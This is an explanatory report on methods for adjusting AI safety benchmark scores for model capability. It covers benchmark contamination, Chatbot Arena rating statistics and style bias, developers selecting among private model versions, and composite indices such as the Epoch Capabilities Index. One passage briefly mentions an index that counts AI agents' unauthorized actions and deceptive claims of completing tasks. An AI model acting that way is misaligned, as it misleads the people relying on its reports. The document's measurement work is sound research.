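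MMLU is especially prone to contamination, which happens when test questions appear in training text, because students collected its questions from free online sources, including practice material for medical licensing and graduate entrance exams. Training text could have included many of the questions even before the benchmark existed.

Contamination distorts the adjusted safety scores when it raises some models' capability scores more than others'. If it raised every model's score equally, the whole line would shift and the residuals would stay the same. But if a leak adds 5 points to one model's exam score, the line with a slope of 0.9 predicts 4.5 more safety points for that model, and its adjusted score falls by about that much. A developer that filtered its training text carefully would then get a better residual than one that didn't, even if their models were equally safe.

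Test conditions also change the score. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% when given up to five worked examples before each question and about 37.7% with none. In 2023, Google reported that Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% on MMLU, ahead of GPT-4, using a method that drew 32 reasoned answers per question. With the usual five examples and no written reasoning, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below GPT-4's 86.4%. An analyst who copies figures from developers' announcements may therefore be comparing testing methods. Rerunning all the models under the same conditions, as Wang and colleagues did for their audit of agent safety benchmarks, solves this problem but not contamination.

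The last weakness is narrow content. The two exams leave out planning and tool use, and they also measure different skills. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, ran 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight underlying skills by factor analysis, which looks for a few unobserved variables behind many correlated scores. GPQA was tied mainly to graduate-level reasoning (a loading of 0.68), and MMLU mainly to a skill that covers drawing inferences from short passages (0.64). MMLU also had the largest share of variance that the eight skills did not explain, 38%. The two exams can therefore give quite different estimates of a model's capability, so averaging them is safer than using either one alone.

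### How votes become an arena rating

LMSYS, a research group, started Chatbot Arena in 2023, and the project later became a company, now called Arena. A visitor to the website types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the names after the vote, and only votes between anonymous models count toward the ranking.

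A raw win rate would be unfair, since some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every model a single rating $R$ and assumes that the chance of a win depends only on the difference between two ratings:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) reports that an early 2024 version of GPT-4 was about 90 points ahead of GPT-3.5. With that lead, people should prefer GPT-4's answer about 63% of the time, since $1/(1 + 10^{-90/400}) \approx 1/1.596 \approx 0.63$. A 400-point lead corresponds to 91%.

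To find the ratings, Arena runs a logistic regression, which chooses the values that make the actual votes most probable. For each vote, the model on the left gets +1, the model on the right gets −1, and all others get 0. The regression then estimates a strength $\beta$ for each model from who won, and the published rating is this strength on a stretched scale:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B)}}, \qquad R = \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\beta + \text{constant} \approx 174\,\beta + \text{constant}.$$

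With two models and no ties, one can do this by hand. If A wins 627 of 1,000 votes, the difference in strength is $\ln(627/373) \approx 0.52$, which is 90 rating points. With more models, the regression also uses indirect evidence. If A is 90 points above B and B is 90 points above C, the regression predicts that A beats C 74% of the time, even if no one has compared the two directly.

Such predictions require preferences to be consistent. If people preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of ratings could fit their votes. The comparisons must also link all the models, directly or through other models.

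Many people still call these ratings "Elo", a name that comes from chess, where players' ratings change after each game. Chatbot Arena used that method at first. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains that fitting all votes at once is better because the result converges to the true ratings, where they exist, while the running Elo score doesn't.

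Researchers at the University of Michigan (2025) found that Bradley-Terry rankings were accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons, and that a new model could otherwise look stronger than it was. They got more consistent results with Glicko, a rating system from competitive gaming. Arena now weights votes differently in the regression to correct for uneven sampling. Reweighting can remove a bias, but a rating based on 1,000 votes is still less certain than one based on 50,000.

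### Why use an arena rating

Arena's users bring their own requests, which include writing, advice and open-ended questions that no multiple-choice exam covers. Arena has no fixed answer key, so a developer can't raise a rating through leaked answers, and new requests come in every day. A rating also has no maximum, so if a new model wins most of its votes against the current leader, its rating goes higher.

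The site has good coverage of open and closed models from many developers. Analysts can also recompute the ratings, because LMArena, as the company was then called, published its leaderboard code and a package for fitting the same statistical model to released votes. For a model that isn't on the site, *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) estimates a rating by combining existing human votes with an AI judge's verdicts on the new model's answers.

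Individual votes are very noisy. When Lushtaku and colleagues judged 200 of the comparisons themselves, their agreement with the original voters had a kappa of 0.2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging thousands of votes reduces this noise but doesn't remove preferences that most voters share, some of which have little to do with capability.

### Length, formatting and tone

Voters like long answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) measured this preference by adding style to the regression. For answer lengths $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ in tokens, the new variable was a normalised version of

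$$\frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B}.$$

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length makes it proportional, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for little between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but a lot between answers of 20 and 40. LMSYS added similar variables for headers, bold text and lists.

Length had a coefficient of 0.249, and no formatting variable's exceeded 0.031. Since the coefficients are on the same scale as $\beta$, one unit of the length variable was equivalent to 43 rating points. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

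Tone also affects arena ratings. In a later analysis of sentiment and emojis, Arena found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. When the regression included tone, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

Part of the style effect may reflect real quality. A worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, and LMSYS acknowledges that its regression can't separate the two. Adjusting for style therefore removes some real capability from the rating along with the padding. The adjusted rating is still usually the better covariate, because a model can write longer and more cheerful answers without being able to do anything new. Analysts should state which version they used, since a change of twelve places can easily alter a residual.

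AI judges are cheaper than human voters but don't avoid this problem. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, 2025) found that AI judges' preferences didn't correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge or instruction following, and that they put style ahead of factual accuracy. In July 2026 Arena began to offer rankings by reward models, which are programs trained on its users' past preferences. Because of that training, they are likely to favor style too.

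### Testing many versions and publishing one

Developers can enter unreleased models in the arena under code names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 10 such versions from Google and 27 from Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. The paper argued that a developer who tries many versions and publishes only the best gets an inflated rating.

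Singh and colleagues disagree with Arena about how much a rating is inflated when a developer tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best score. Their paper reports inconsistent results from simulations, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the simulation only draws random numbers with an arbitrary spread, which determines the size of the gain. Arena's own simulation, which used real votes, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

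A rough calculation supports Arena's figure if the versions are equally good. With 3,000 votes against opponents of similar strength, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest-rated of 50 equally good versions will have a rating that is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. New votes after release then shrink this error.

Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which got ratings of 1069 and 1052. They treated the gap as evidence that multiple entries give a developer an advantage. But each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap could easily be due to chance.

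The other experiment is more worrying for anyone who wants a capability covariate. Two versions of a larger Cohere model, both candidates for release, got ratings of 1097 and 1059. The margins of error were again wide, but if the gap is real, more votes won't close it. Arena can rightly reply that it helped the developer find the version people prefer. But a developer who picks the most popular of 27 versions is selecting partly for length, tone and whatever else voters like. The chosen model's rating can therefore measure its popularity accurately and still overstate its capability.

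The software developer Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address this kind of cherry-picking. Arena's current rules, described in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let every developer test several versions. Arena marks a rating as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release, and removes a model if the public version differs from the one users tested early. These rules address lucky ratings and switched models, but developers can still choose the version that voters like most.

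Developers can also train for the arena. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of arena conversations in a model's fine-tuning data from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, not the live site, as Arena points out, but rankings on the two correlate closely. So a model can get much better at this style of test without improving much in general. Large developers receive the most conversations. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of all the data.

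Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the paper's contributors worked for Cohere, whose models compete in the arena, and Arena sells evaluations to AI developers.

On a safety benchmark where scores rise with capability, an inflated arena rating lowers a model's capability-adjusted safety score. If each rating point predicts 0.1 safety points, a version chosen for its popularity and rated 38 points higher has to score 3.8 points higher on safety to get the same residual.

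### How closely arena ratings follow capability

Maimon and colleagues averaged each model's eight skill scores and compared the averages with arena ratings. The Spearman correlation was 0.73 over 13 models. The correlation changed little when any one model was left out, but with so few models its 95% interval is roughly 0.3 to 0.9.

The figure also depends on how the tests are combined. A plain average of task scores correlated with arena ratings at about 0.86, while a single test of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles correlated at about 0.97. The average of the eight skills gives narrow and broad skills equal weight, so its lower correlation alone isn't evidence against the arena. The results for separate skills are more informative, because ratings rose with general language understanding and factual knowledge but only weakly with numerical precision and graduate-level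 reasoning. Adjusting for an arena rating would therefore leave much of the difference in those last two skills in the residuals.

Nguyen and colleagues found an even weaker correlation between arena ratings and common sense, 0.22 over 24 models, which chance could easily explain. But they measured common sense as agreement with what most people believe, and a strong model has no particular reason to share majority opinions. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether arena ratings track capability.

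A more practical difficulty is that arena ratings can bunch together if most users ask for things that all the leading models do well, even though the ratings have no ceiling. 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports that on the leaderboard for mid-November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1527 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 29th with 1482. That 45-point gap means people would prefer the first model to the 29th only 56% of the time.

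Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh in the arena with 1503 points, level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. It ranks higher on tests of difficult tasks. Artificial Analysis places it first of 74 models, with a score of 65 against a median of 40, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists it as one of the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An analyst who used the arena rating would predict the same safety score for Fable 5.2 and Opus 4.6. If the safety benchmark depends on skill at difficult tasks, any advantage Fable 5.2 has in that skill would be included in its residual.

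### Measures that count as both safety and capability

Some researchers adjust for measures that others classify as safety benchmarks. The table shows how Ren and colleagues classified three of these measures and the correlations they found across chat models.

| Measure | Safety category | Capabilities correlation | Compute correlation | Connection with capability measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
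| Chatbot Arena | Alignment | 62.1% | 61.5% | Often read as overall quality |
| GPQA | Scalable oversight | 77.7% | 77.2% | Part of the covariate used by Wang and colleagues |
| ETHICS | Machine ethics | 82.2% | 81.6% | Some of its questions are in MMLU |

The capability benchmarks in their study had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the researchers called anything below 40% low. All three measures are therefore closely tied to capability. But a correlation of 62% leaves room for an arena rating to reflect something besides capability, which matters for adjustment if it includes good conduct.

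Adjusting for GPQA almost certainly doesn't remove the safety differences an analyst wants to measure. The test belongs to research on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise models that know more than they do, because a non-expert can try to get the right answer from a model and the researcher can check the result. But the questions are about science, and the score doesn't reward honesty or restraint. Adjusting for it therefore removes scientific knowledge and reasoning, as the analyst intended. The exception is a study that uses GPQA accuracy as its safety score, because adjusting a score for itself removes all of its variation.

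MMLU overlaps with safety a little more. One of its 57 subjects, moral scenarios, includes questions from ETHICS, a test of whether models recognise common moral judgments. An analyst adjusting a machine-ethics score can leave that subject out. In the factor analysis by Maimon and colleagues, MMLU also shared its main skill with the bias test BBQ. This fits the evidence that BBQ accuracy depends heavily on reading comprehension, so adjusting BBQ scores for MMLU probably removes the effect of reading comprehension, as it should.

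An arena rating is a harder case, because voters may reward honesty or care along with correct answers. Suppose that a safety score is the sum of capability $C$ and good conduct $U$, and that the rating rewards capability fully and conduct half as much:

$$S = C + U, \qquad R = C + 0.5\,U.$$

Let $C$ and $U$ be uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. The regression of $S$ on $R$ has a slope of $(1 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.25) = 1.2$, and the residual is

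$$S - 1.2R = -0.2\,C + 0.4\,U.$$

The analyst wanted the adjusted score to measure $U$ alone, but it reflects only 40% of each improvement in conduct and falls as models become more capable. A developer that made its model more honest would lose most of the credit because users noticed the change and voted for the model.

Voters may also rate a model lower for good conduct, such as refusing a request. If the rating is $R = C - 0.5\,U$, the slope is 0.4 and the residual becomes $0.6\,C + 1.2\,U$. The adjustment then gives conduct too much weight and leaves more than half of the capability effect in place.

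Both effects are plausible, and which one is stronger probably depends on the kind of safety. Maimon and colleagues found that models that did well on the skill covering bias avoidance had lower arena ratings, and they suggest that users find cautious or rigid answers less helpful. Voters may also penalize honesty when the truth is unwelcome, given how much they like a positive tone. But they are likely to reward careful instruction-following, which makes a model safer in some respects and more pleasant to use.

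An analyst who has no better covariate can reduce the overlap between arena ratings and safety scores by refitting the ratings. LMSYS notes that the style variables could include words associated with refusal, which would remove part of the penalty for declining a request. The analyst could also use only votes on mathematics and coding requests, where a model's conduct rarely decides the vote, but the ratings would then cover a narrower range of capabilities.

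In October 2026, Arena introduced a separate Alignment Index for AI agents, which counts unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive claims to have completed a task. The capability measure used to adjust this index should come from a source other than Arena, because Arena's users and their requests could influence both the index and Arena's capability rating.

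## Controlling for one factor or index built from many benchmarks

Researchers can get a broader capability covariate than one exam or rating by combining many benchmark scores into a single number. The simplest way is to average the scores. Researchers can also weight them using the correlations between benchmarks, or fit a statistical model that estimates how hard each benchmark is along with capability.

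### How Ren and colleagues compute a capability score

Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks. MMLU contains exam questions on academic subjects, MedQA on medicine, and ARC Challenge on school science. GSM8K contains school math word problems, and MATH contains competition problems. HellaSwag, Winogrande, PIQA and COPA test common sense, LogiQA and BBH test reasoning, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

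The calculation has four steps:

1. Arrange the scores in a table with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark.
2. Standardize each column by subtracting the benchmark's average and dividing by its standard deviation. A value of +1 then means one standard deviation above the average model. Without this step, the benchmarks with the widest spread of scores would dominate.
3. Find the first principal component, which is the set of weights that makes the weighted sum of scores vary as much as possible across models. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, because otherwise one could increase the variance just by making every weight larger.
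4. Multiply each model's standardized scores by the weights and add up the results. Mathematicians call this projecting the model onto the component.

If $B_{ij}$ is the score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$, $\bar{B}_j$ and $d_j$ are that benchmark's average and standard deviation, and $w_j$ is its weight, then

$$z_{ij} = \frac{B_{ij}-\bar{B}_j}{d_j}, \qquad \text{capability score}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j\, z_{ij}.$$

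The weights depend only on how the benchmarks correlate with one another. Ren and colleagues used Spearman correlations at this stage, which limits the influence of a single extreme score on the weights.

Zero on this scale is the average of the 26 models. If the twelve weights were equal, dividing a model's capability score by $\sqrt{12}$ would give its average standardized score. The weights are nearly equal, so the last column of the table is a fair approximation.

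| Chat model | Capability score | Approximate average standardized score |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 4.85 | +1.4 |
| DBRX | 3.59 | +1.0 |
| Qwen-1.5 110B | 2.46 | +0.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.21 | +0.3 |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | −0.65 | −0.2 |
| Falcon 7B | −3.69 | −1.1 |
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | −7.56 | −2.2 |

Ren and colleagues calculated capability scores for 27 base models separately. Llama 3 70B scores 4.47 as a base model and 4.58 as a chat model, but this doesn't mean that chat training made it more capable, because the two scores have different zero points and weights.

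### An example with two benchmarks

Suppose there are only two benchmarks and their correlation is 0.8. The correlation table is

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1.8\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = 0.2\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying by $R$ scales the vector (1, 1) by 1.8 and the vector (1, −1) by 0.2, without changing the direction of either. These are the variances along the two directions. Each standardized benchmark has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 2, and the first component accounts for 1.8/2 = 90% of it. The difference between the two benchmarks accounts for the other 10%.

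For the squared weights to add up to 1, each weight must be $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. A model that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on one benchmark and 0.5 on the other gets a score of 0.71 × 1.5 + 0.71 × 0.5 ≈ 1.41, while its plain average is 1.0.

With two positively correlated benchmarks, the component score is always the average multiplied by $\sqrt{2}$. Rescaling a covariate does not change regression residuals, so the component score and the average give the same adjusted safety scores.

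If two benchmarks have a positive correlation $r$, their first principal component explains $(1+r)/2$ of the variance. Even two nearly unrelated benchmarks would therefore have a first component that explains about half the variance, so a large share isn't impressive until one compares it with what chance would produce.

### Averages, components and common factors

A benchmark score reflects features of the test itself, such as its answer format, as well as the model's capability. A common-factor model estimates this test-specific part separately for each benchmark, but principal component analysis doesn't.

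Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, sets out the algebra. Let $B$ now be the table with benchmarks as rows and models as columns. The common-factor model is

$$B = LF + E,$$

where $L$ holds the loadings, $F$ holds each model's factor scores, and $E$ holds the errors belonging to each benchmark. Principal component analysis instead writes $B = WT$, where $W$ holds the weights and $T$ the component scores, and then keeps only the first component or the first few. Kearns points out that, read as a factor model, this sets $E = 0$, as if all the variance in the scores were common to the benchmarks. Dropping the later components does leave a remainder, but nothing in the method treats it as separate errors of the individual benchmarks.

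In a model with one factor, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. The correlation in the two-benchmark example is 0.8, so if the loadings are equal, each is $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$, and the factor accounts for 80% of the variance. The first principal component accounted for 90%, and the extra 10 percentage points are variance specific to the individual benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* uses factor analysis for this reason.

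With three benchmarks, the methods also give different weights. Suppose benchmarks A and B correlate at 0.8 with each other and at 0.5 with benchmark C. The loadings that reproduce these correlations are 0.89 for A and B and 0.56 for C. A benchmark's squared loading is the share of its variance that comes from the common factor. The rest is its own error, which is 0.20 of the variance for A and B and 0.69 for C. The best estimate of the factor weights each benchmark in proportion to its loading divided by its error variance. The weights in the table are rescaled to add up to 1, apart from rounding.

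| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| First principal component | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Common factor | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.08 |

The component is close to an average here, but the common factor gives C almost no weight. That is right if C is a noisy test, but not if C is a good coding test and A and B are two similar mathematics tests. In that case, C's error term would include real coding skill, and the "general" factor would mostly measure mathematics. A common factor is therefore a good choice for a varied set of benchmarks, but when several are near-copies, an analyst should merge those first.

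*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) fits a common-factor model to the scores of 156 LLMs on ten benchmarks, using principal axis factoring. This method replaces each 1 on the diagonal of the correlation table, which represents a benchmark's whole variance, with an estimate of the variance that benchmark shares with the others. All ten loadings were above 0.76, so a plain average would probably rank the LLMs in much the same way.

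### Does a component beat an average?

adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) summarized the safetywashing study in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A reader called shash42 asked why projecting onto a principal component was better than comparing average accuracies. adamk, one of the researchers, replied that both methods are weighted combinations, and that the component gives more weight to benchmarks that better discriminate between models. He considered this a more principled way to choose weights, but suspected that averages would give very similar results.

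Standardizing gives every benchmark the same variance, so a benchmark's weight depends on how closely it correlates with the other benchmarks, not on how far apart it spreads the models.

The published correlations suggest that adamk was right about the results. Among chat models, eleven of the twelve benchmarks have correlations between 80% and 90% with the capability score, and only MATH is lower, at 61.5%. If one treats these figures as loadings, they are proportional to the weights, so MATH counts about 70% as much as a typical benchmark and the others count almost equally. The correlation between the component and the plain average is then the sum of the twelve loadings divided by the square root of the sum of all the entries in the correlation table:

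$$\frac{9.96}{\sqrt{12 + 132 \times 0.675}} \approx 0.99.$$

The 12 comes from the diagonal of the table, and the other 132 entries average 0.675. The calculation is approximate because the published figures are rank correlations, but for these models an average would have worked about as well.

Two capability scales can rank models almost identically and still lead to different conclusions. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) compares two scales for 14 models, its own index and the first principal component of five sub-scores. The rank correlation between the scales is 0.97, but the four strongest models span 0.42 on the index and only 0.13 on the component. Switching to the component changed 30% of the paper's verdicts. Those verdicts weren't about safety benchmarks, but the same problem could affect safety scores adjusted by regression, because residuals also depend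 on the distances between models. Spearman correlations ignore those distances, so they are less sensitive to this problem.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Ordinary principal component analysis needs a score for every model on every benchmark. Ren and colleagues could get a complete set by running the benchmarks themselves, but analysts who rely on published scores are usually missing some. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), for example, has only 19 models with scores on all five of its core benchmarks.

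The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does not require a score for every model on every benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the original method and applies it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The index has since grown to 41 benchmarks.

The index has one number for each model, its capability $C_m$, and two for each benchmark, its difficulty $D_b$ and its slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

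$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula from the arena, with a benchmark in place of the opposing model and a slope added. A model should score 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML, a machine-learning coding test, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. If a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI separates models near that difficulty more sharply but is informative over a narrower range than WeirdML.

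Overlapping tests make it possible to compare models that never took the same benchmark. Suppose that an old model has taken only an easy test and scored 60%, and a new model has taken only a hard test and scored 50%. A third model has taken both, scoring 80% on the easy test and 30% on the hard one. Let both slopes be 0.1. Rearranging the formula gives

$$C_m - D_b = \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\ln\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}}.$$

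- The third model is $10\ln(0.8/0.2) = 13.9$ points above the easy test's difficulty and $10\ln(0.3/0.7) = -8.5$ points from the hard test's. The hard test is therefore 22.3 points harder, allowing for rounding.
- The old model is $10\ln(0.6/0.4) = 4.1$ points above the easy test's difficulty.
- The new model is exactly at the hard test's difficulty, so it is about 22.3 − 4.1 = 18.2 points more capable than the old one, although its raw score is lower.

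Nobody knows the slopes in advance, and a comparison through only one shared model would be fragile, so Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Its current method is Bayesian. Epoch AI starts with a wide range of possible values and uses the scores to estimate which are plausible. Each model gets an average estimate and a 90% interval. Epoch AI also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so that an erratic benchmark has less influence. In effect, the ECI is a common-factor model with a curve instead of a straight line, where the slope corresponds to the loading.

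Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale. The predictions stay the same if one adds 10 points to every capability and difficulty, or if one doubles the capabilities and difficulties and halves the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving the benchmark WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On the original scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so one original unit is roughly 24 ECI points.

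Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model an ECI. Under the stricter rule in its technical documentation, at least four scores must lie between 10% and 90% after normalization, because scores near either end do little to distinguish models. A model that meets the requirement keeps all its scores, including those outside that range.

Analysts who take ECI values for a safety study should check two things:

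- **Reasoning effort.** According to *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, Epoch AI publishes one value per model, based on its best score on each benchmark, so the four effort settings of Claude Fable 5 all share one ECI. If a safety benchmark ran at low effort, the ECI would overstate the capability that the model was using.
- **Coverage.** In a discussion under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the organization explained that it gives priority to frontier models, so coverage of smaller ones is patchier. Researchers often test safety methods on small open models, and some of those may have no ECI.

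### What pooling gains

Pooling benchmarks reduces the influence of variance specific to any one of them. In Ren and colleagues' data, the average correlation between benchmarks is 0.675, which implies that about a third of a typical benchmark's variance is specific to it. If these specific parts are independent, they make up only about 4% of the variance of a twelve-benchmark average.

Contamination of a single test also matters less. In the earlier example, a leak that added 5 points to one exam raised the predicted safety score by 4.5. If the covariate is an average of twelve exams, the same leak raises both the covariate and the predicted score by only about 0.4 points.

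Averaging doesn't help if a developer trains for many popular benchmarks at once. Ho and colleagues looked for this by fitting their model separately to benchmarks that AI companies had reported results for and to those they hadn't. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units (about 3 ECI points) higher on the reported set, a difference that chance could explain. But this average over all models could hide large differences between developers. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that open-weight models are more heavily optimized for benchmarks. If so, their ECI is inflated, which lowers their adjusted safety scores.

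Pooling benchmarks also helps when no single one suits both old and new models. GPT-2 would score 0% on FrontierMath, a research-level mathematics benchmark, and nearly all recent models would get top marks on WinoGrande. The ECI can still put both generations on one scale by using the models in between to link them.

Pooled capability estimates predict METR's time horizon, a measure outside the index, better than most single benchmarks do, which suggests that pooling improves the measurement. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line that predicts the logarithm of the time horizon from their pooled estimates, using about 60% of the models, and tested it on the rest. The $R^2$ was 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 0.62 across 18 single benchmarks. A few single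 benchmarks did better, but with no more than 13 models each. All these measures rise with release date, which probably inflates every $R^2$.

### Weights, updates and units

The choice of benchmarks affects what the index measures. For example, Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty makes the ECI method count it roughly twice, although no model has answered a new question.

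Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, describes a more realistic case. If benchmark designers add many difficult coding tests, a model that is good at coding will rise on the index partly because more of the tests measure coding. He thinks this may explain some of the apparent acceleration in 2024, when reasoning models and many new reasoning benchmarks arrived at about the same time. In his analysis, benchmarks released from 2024 onward have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. He considers this consistent with his explanation but far from conclusive.

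Ho and colleagues tested how much their results depend on the benchmarks by removing random selections of them 100 times. The estimated rate of progress had a median of 0.54 units a year and a 95% range of 0.43 to 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the full set, so the trend doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. But random removal leaves the mix of subjects about the same on average, so it doesn't address Lewis's objection.

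The choice of models also affects the weights. MATH has a low weight in Ren and colleagues' score because it correlated less with the other benchmarks among open chat models in 2024. Among recent reasoning models, difficult mathematics might correlate much more strongly with the other benchmarks and get a higher weight. adamk acknowledged on LessWrong that a safety benchmark's capabilities correlation depends on both the models and the capability benchmarks, and thought the method made most sense for models given the same kind of training.

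Adding a new model means recomputing the score. In Ren and colleagues' method, the new model changes every benchmark's average and standard deviation, and usually the weights. ECI values can also shift slightly for models whose data haven't changed. If the shift only moves or stretches the whole scale, the residuals stay the same. If it changes the relative distances between models, a model's adjusted safety score can change even though nobody has retested it. An analyst can prevent this by keeping the averages, standard deviations and weights from a fixed reference set, or by recording the date of the ECI values.

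Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so that in theory a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it. Lewis objects that the size of each interval depends on the assumed curve. A rise from 90% to 95% on a benchmark counts as 1.8 times as much progress as a rise from 50% to 60% with the logistic curve, but half as much with a straight line.

The data don't show which curve is right. Ho and colleagues also fitted a version with straight lines that level off at 0% and 100%, and it explained the scores about as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.868 against 0.864. The choice of curve matters less for the broad picture, since Lewis found a correlation of about 0.97 between ECI values and the models' rank order.

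Adjusting safety scores for ECI with linear regression assumes that every ECI point corresponds to the same change in the safety score. If points near the frontier represent larger or smaller gains than those lower down, a straight line can predict safety scores that are too high or too low for all the strongest models. An analyst can check for this by repeating the adjustment with ranks or a curved line, and should be wary of any residual whose sign changes between methods.

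## Controlling for several capabilities, release date or developer

Two models with the same capability score can still differ in a particular skill, such as operating software, and that difference ends up in their residuals on any safety benchmark that depends on the skill. Linear regression can reduce this problem by using several covariates at once:

$$\hat{s}_i = a + b_1c_{i1} + b_2c_{i2} + \dots$$

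The regression can include additional covariates, such as more capability scores, the model's release date, or an indicator for its developer. Each slope is the change in the predicted safety score when one covariate increases by one unit and the others stay the same.

Most benchmarks correlate closely with a single capability index. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and the ECI. This is partly because the ECI is calculated from all of those benchmarks. But the lowest correlation was 0.46, so an index can measure a particular skill poorly.

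### Epoch AI's second component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains in the ECI's data beyond general capability. The analysis covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Like the ECI, it uses each model's best score across reasoning settings. Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, giving more weight to the more similar ones, and then ran a principal component analysis.

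The first component captured about half the variance and gave the benchmarks positive, fairly similar weights. The second gave positive weights to tests of agents and negative weights to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. These seven benchmarks account for over 80% of its total weight:

| Benchmark | Task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
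| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting physical motion from images | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −0.35 |

The five models with the highest scores on this component were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". The five lowest were OpenAI models, including GPT-5 and o4-mini. GPT-5's low score means that it was better at vision and mathematics than one would expect from its agentic scores, not that it was a weak agent.

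The evidence for a second component is not strong. It was of borderline significance in parallel analysis, which compares components with those found in random data. Using similar models to fill gaps in the data can also make the data look more regular than they are. Still, the pattern fits Anthropic's focus on agentic coding, and Epoch AI takes it as slight evidence that developers can raise some abilities without raising others. The models at both ends date from 2024 and 2025, so this year's Claude models may not have the same profile.

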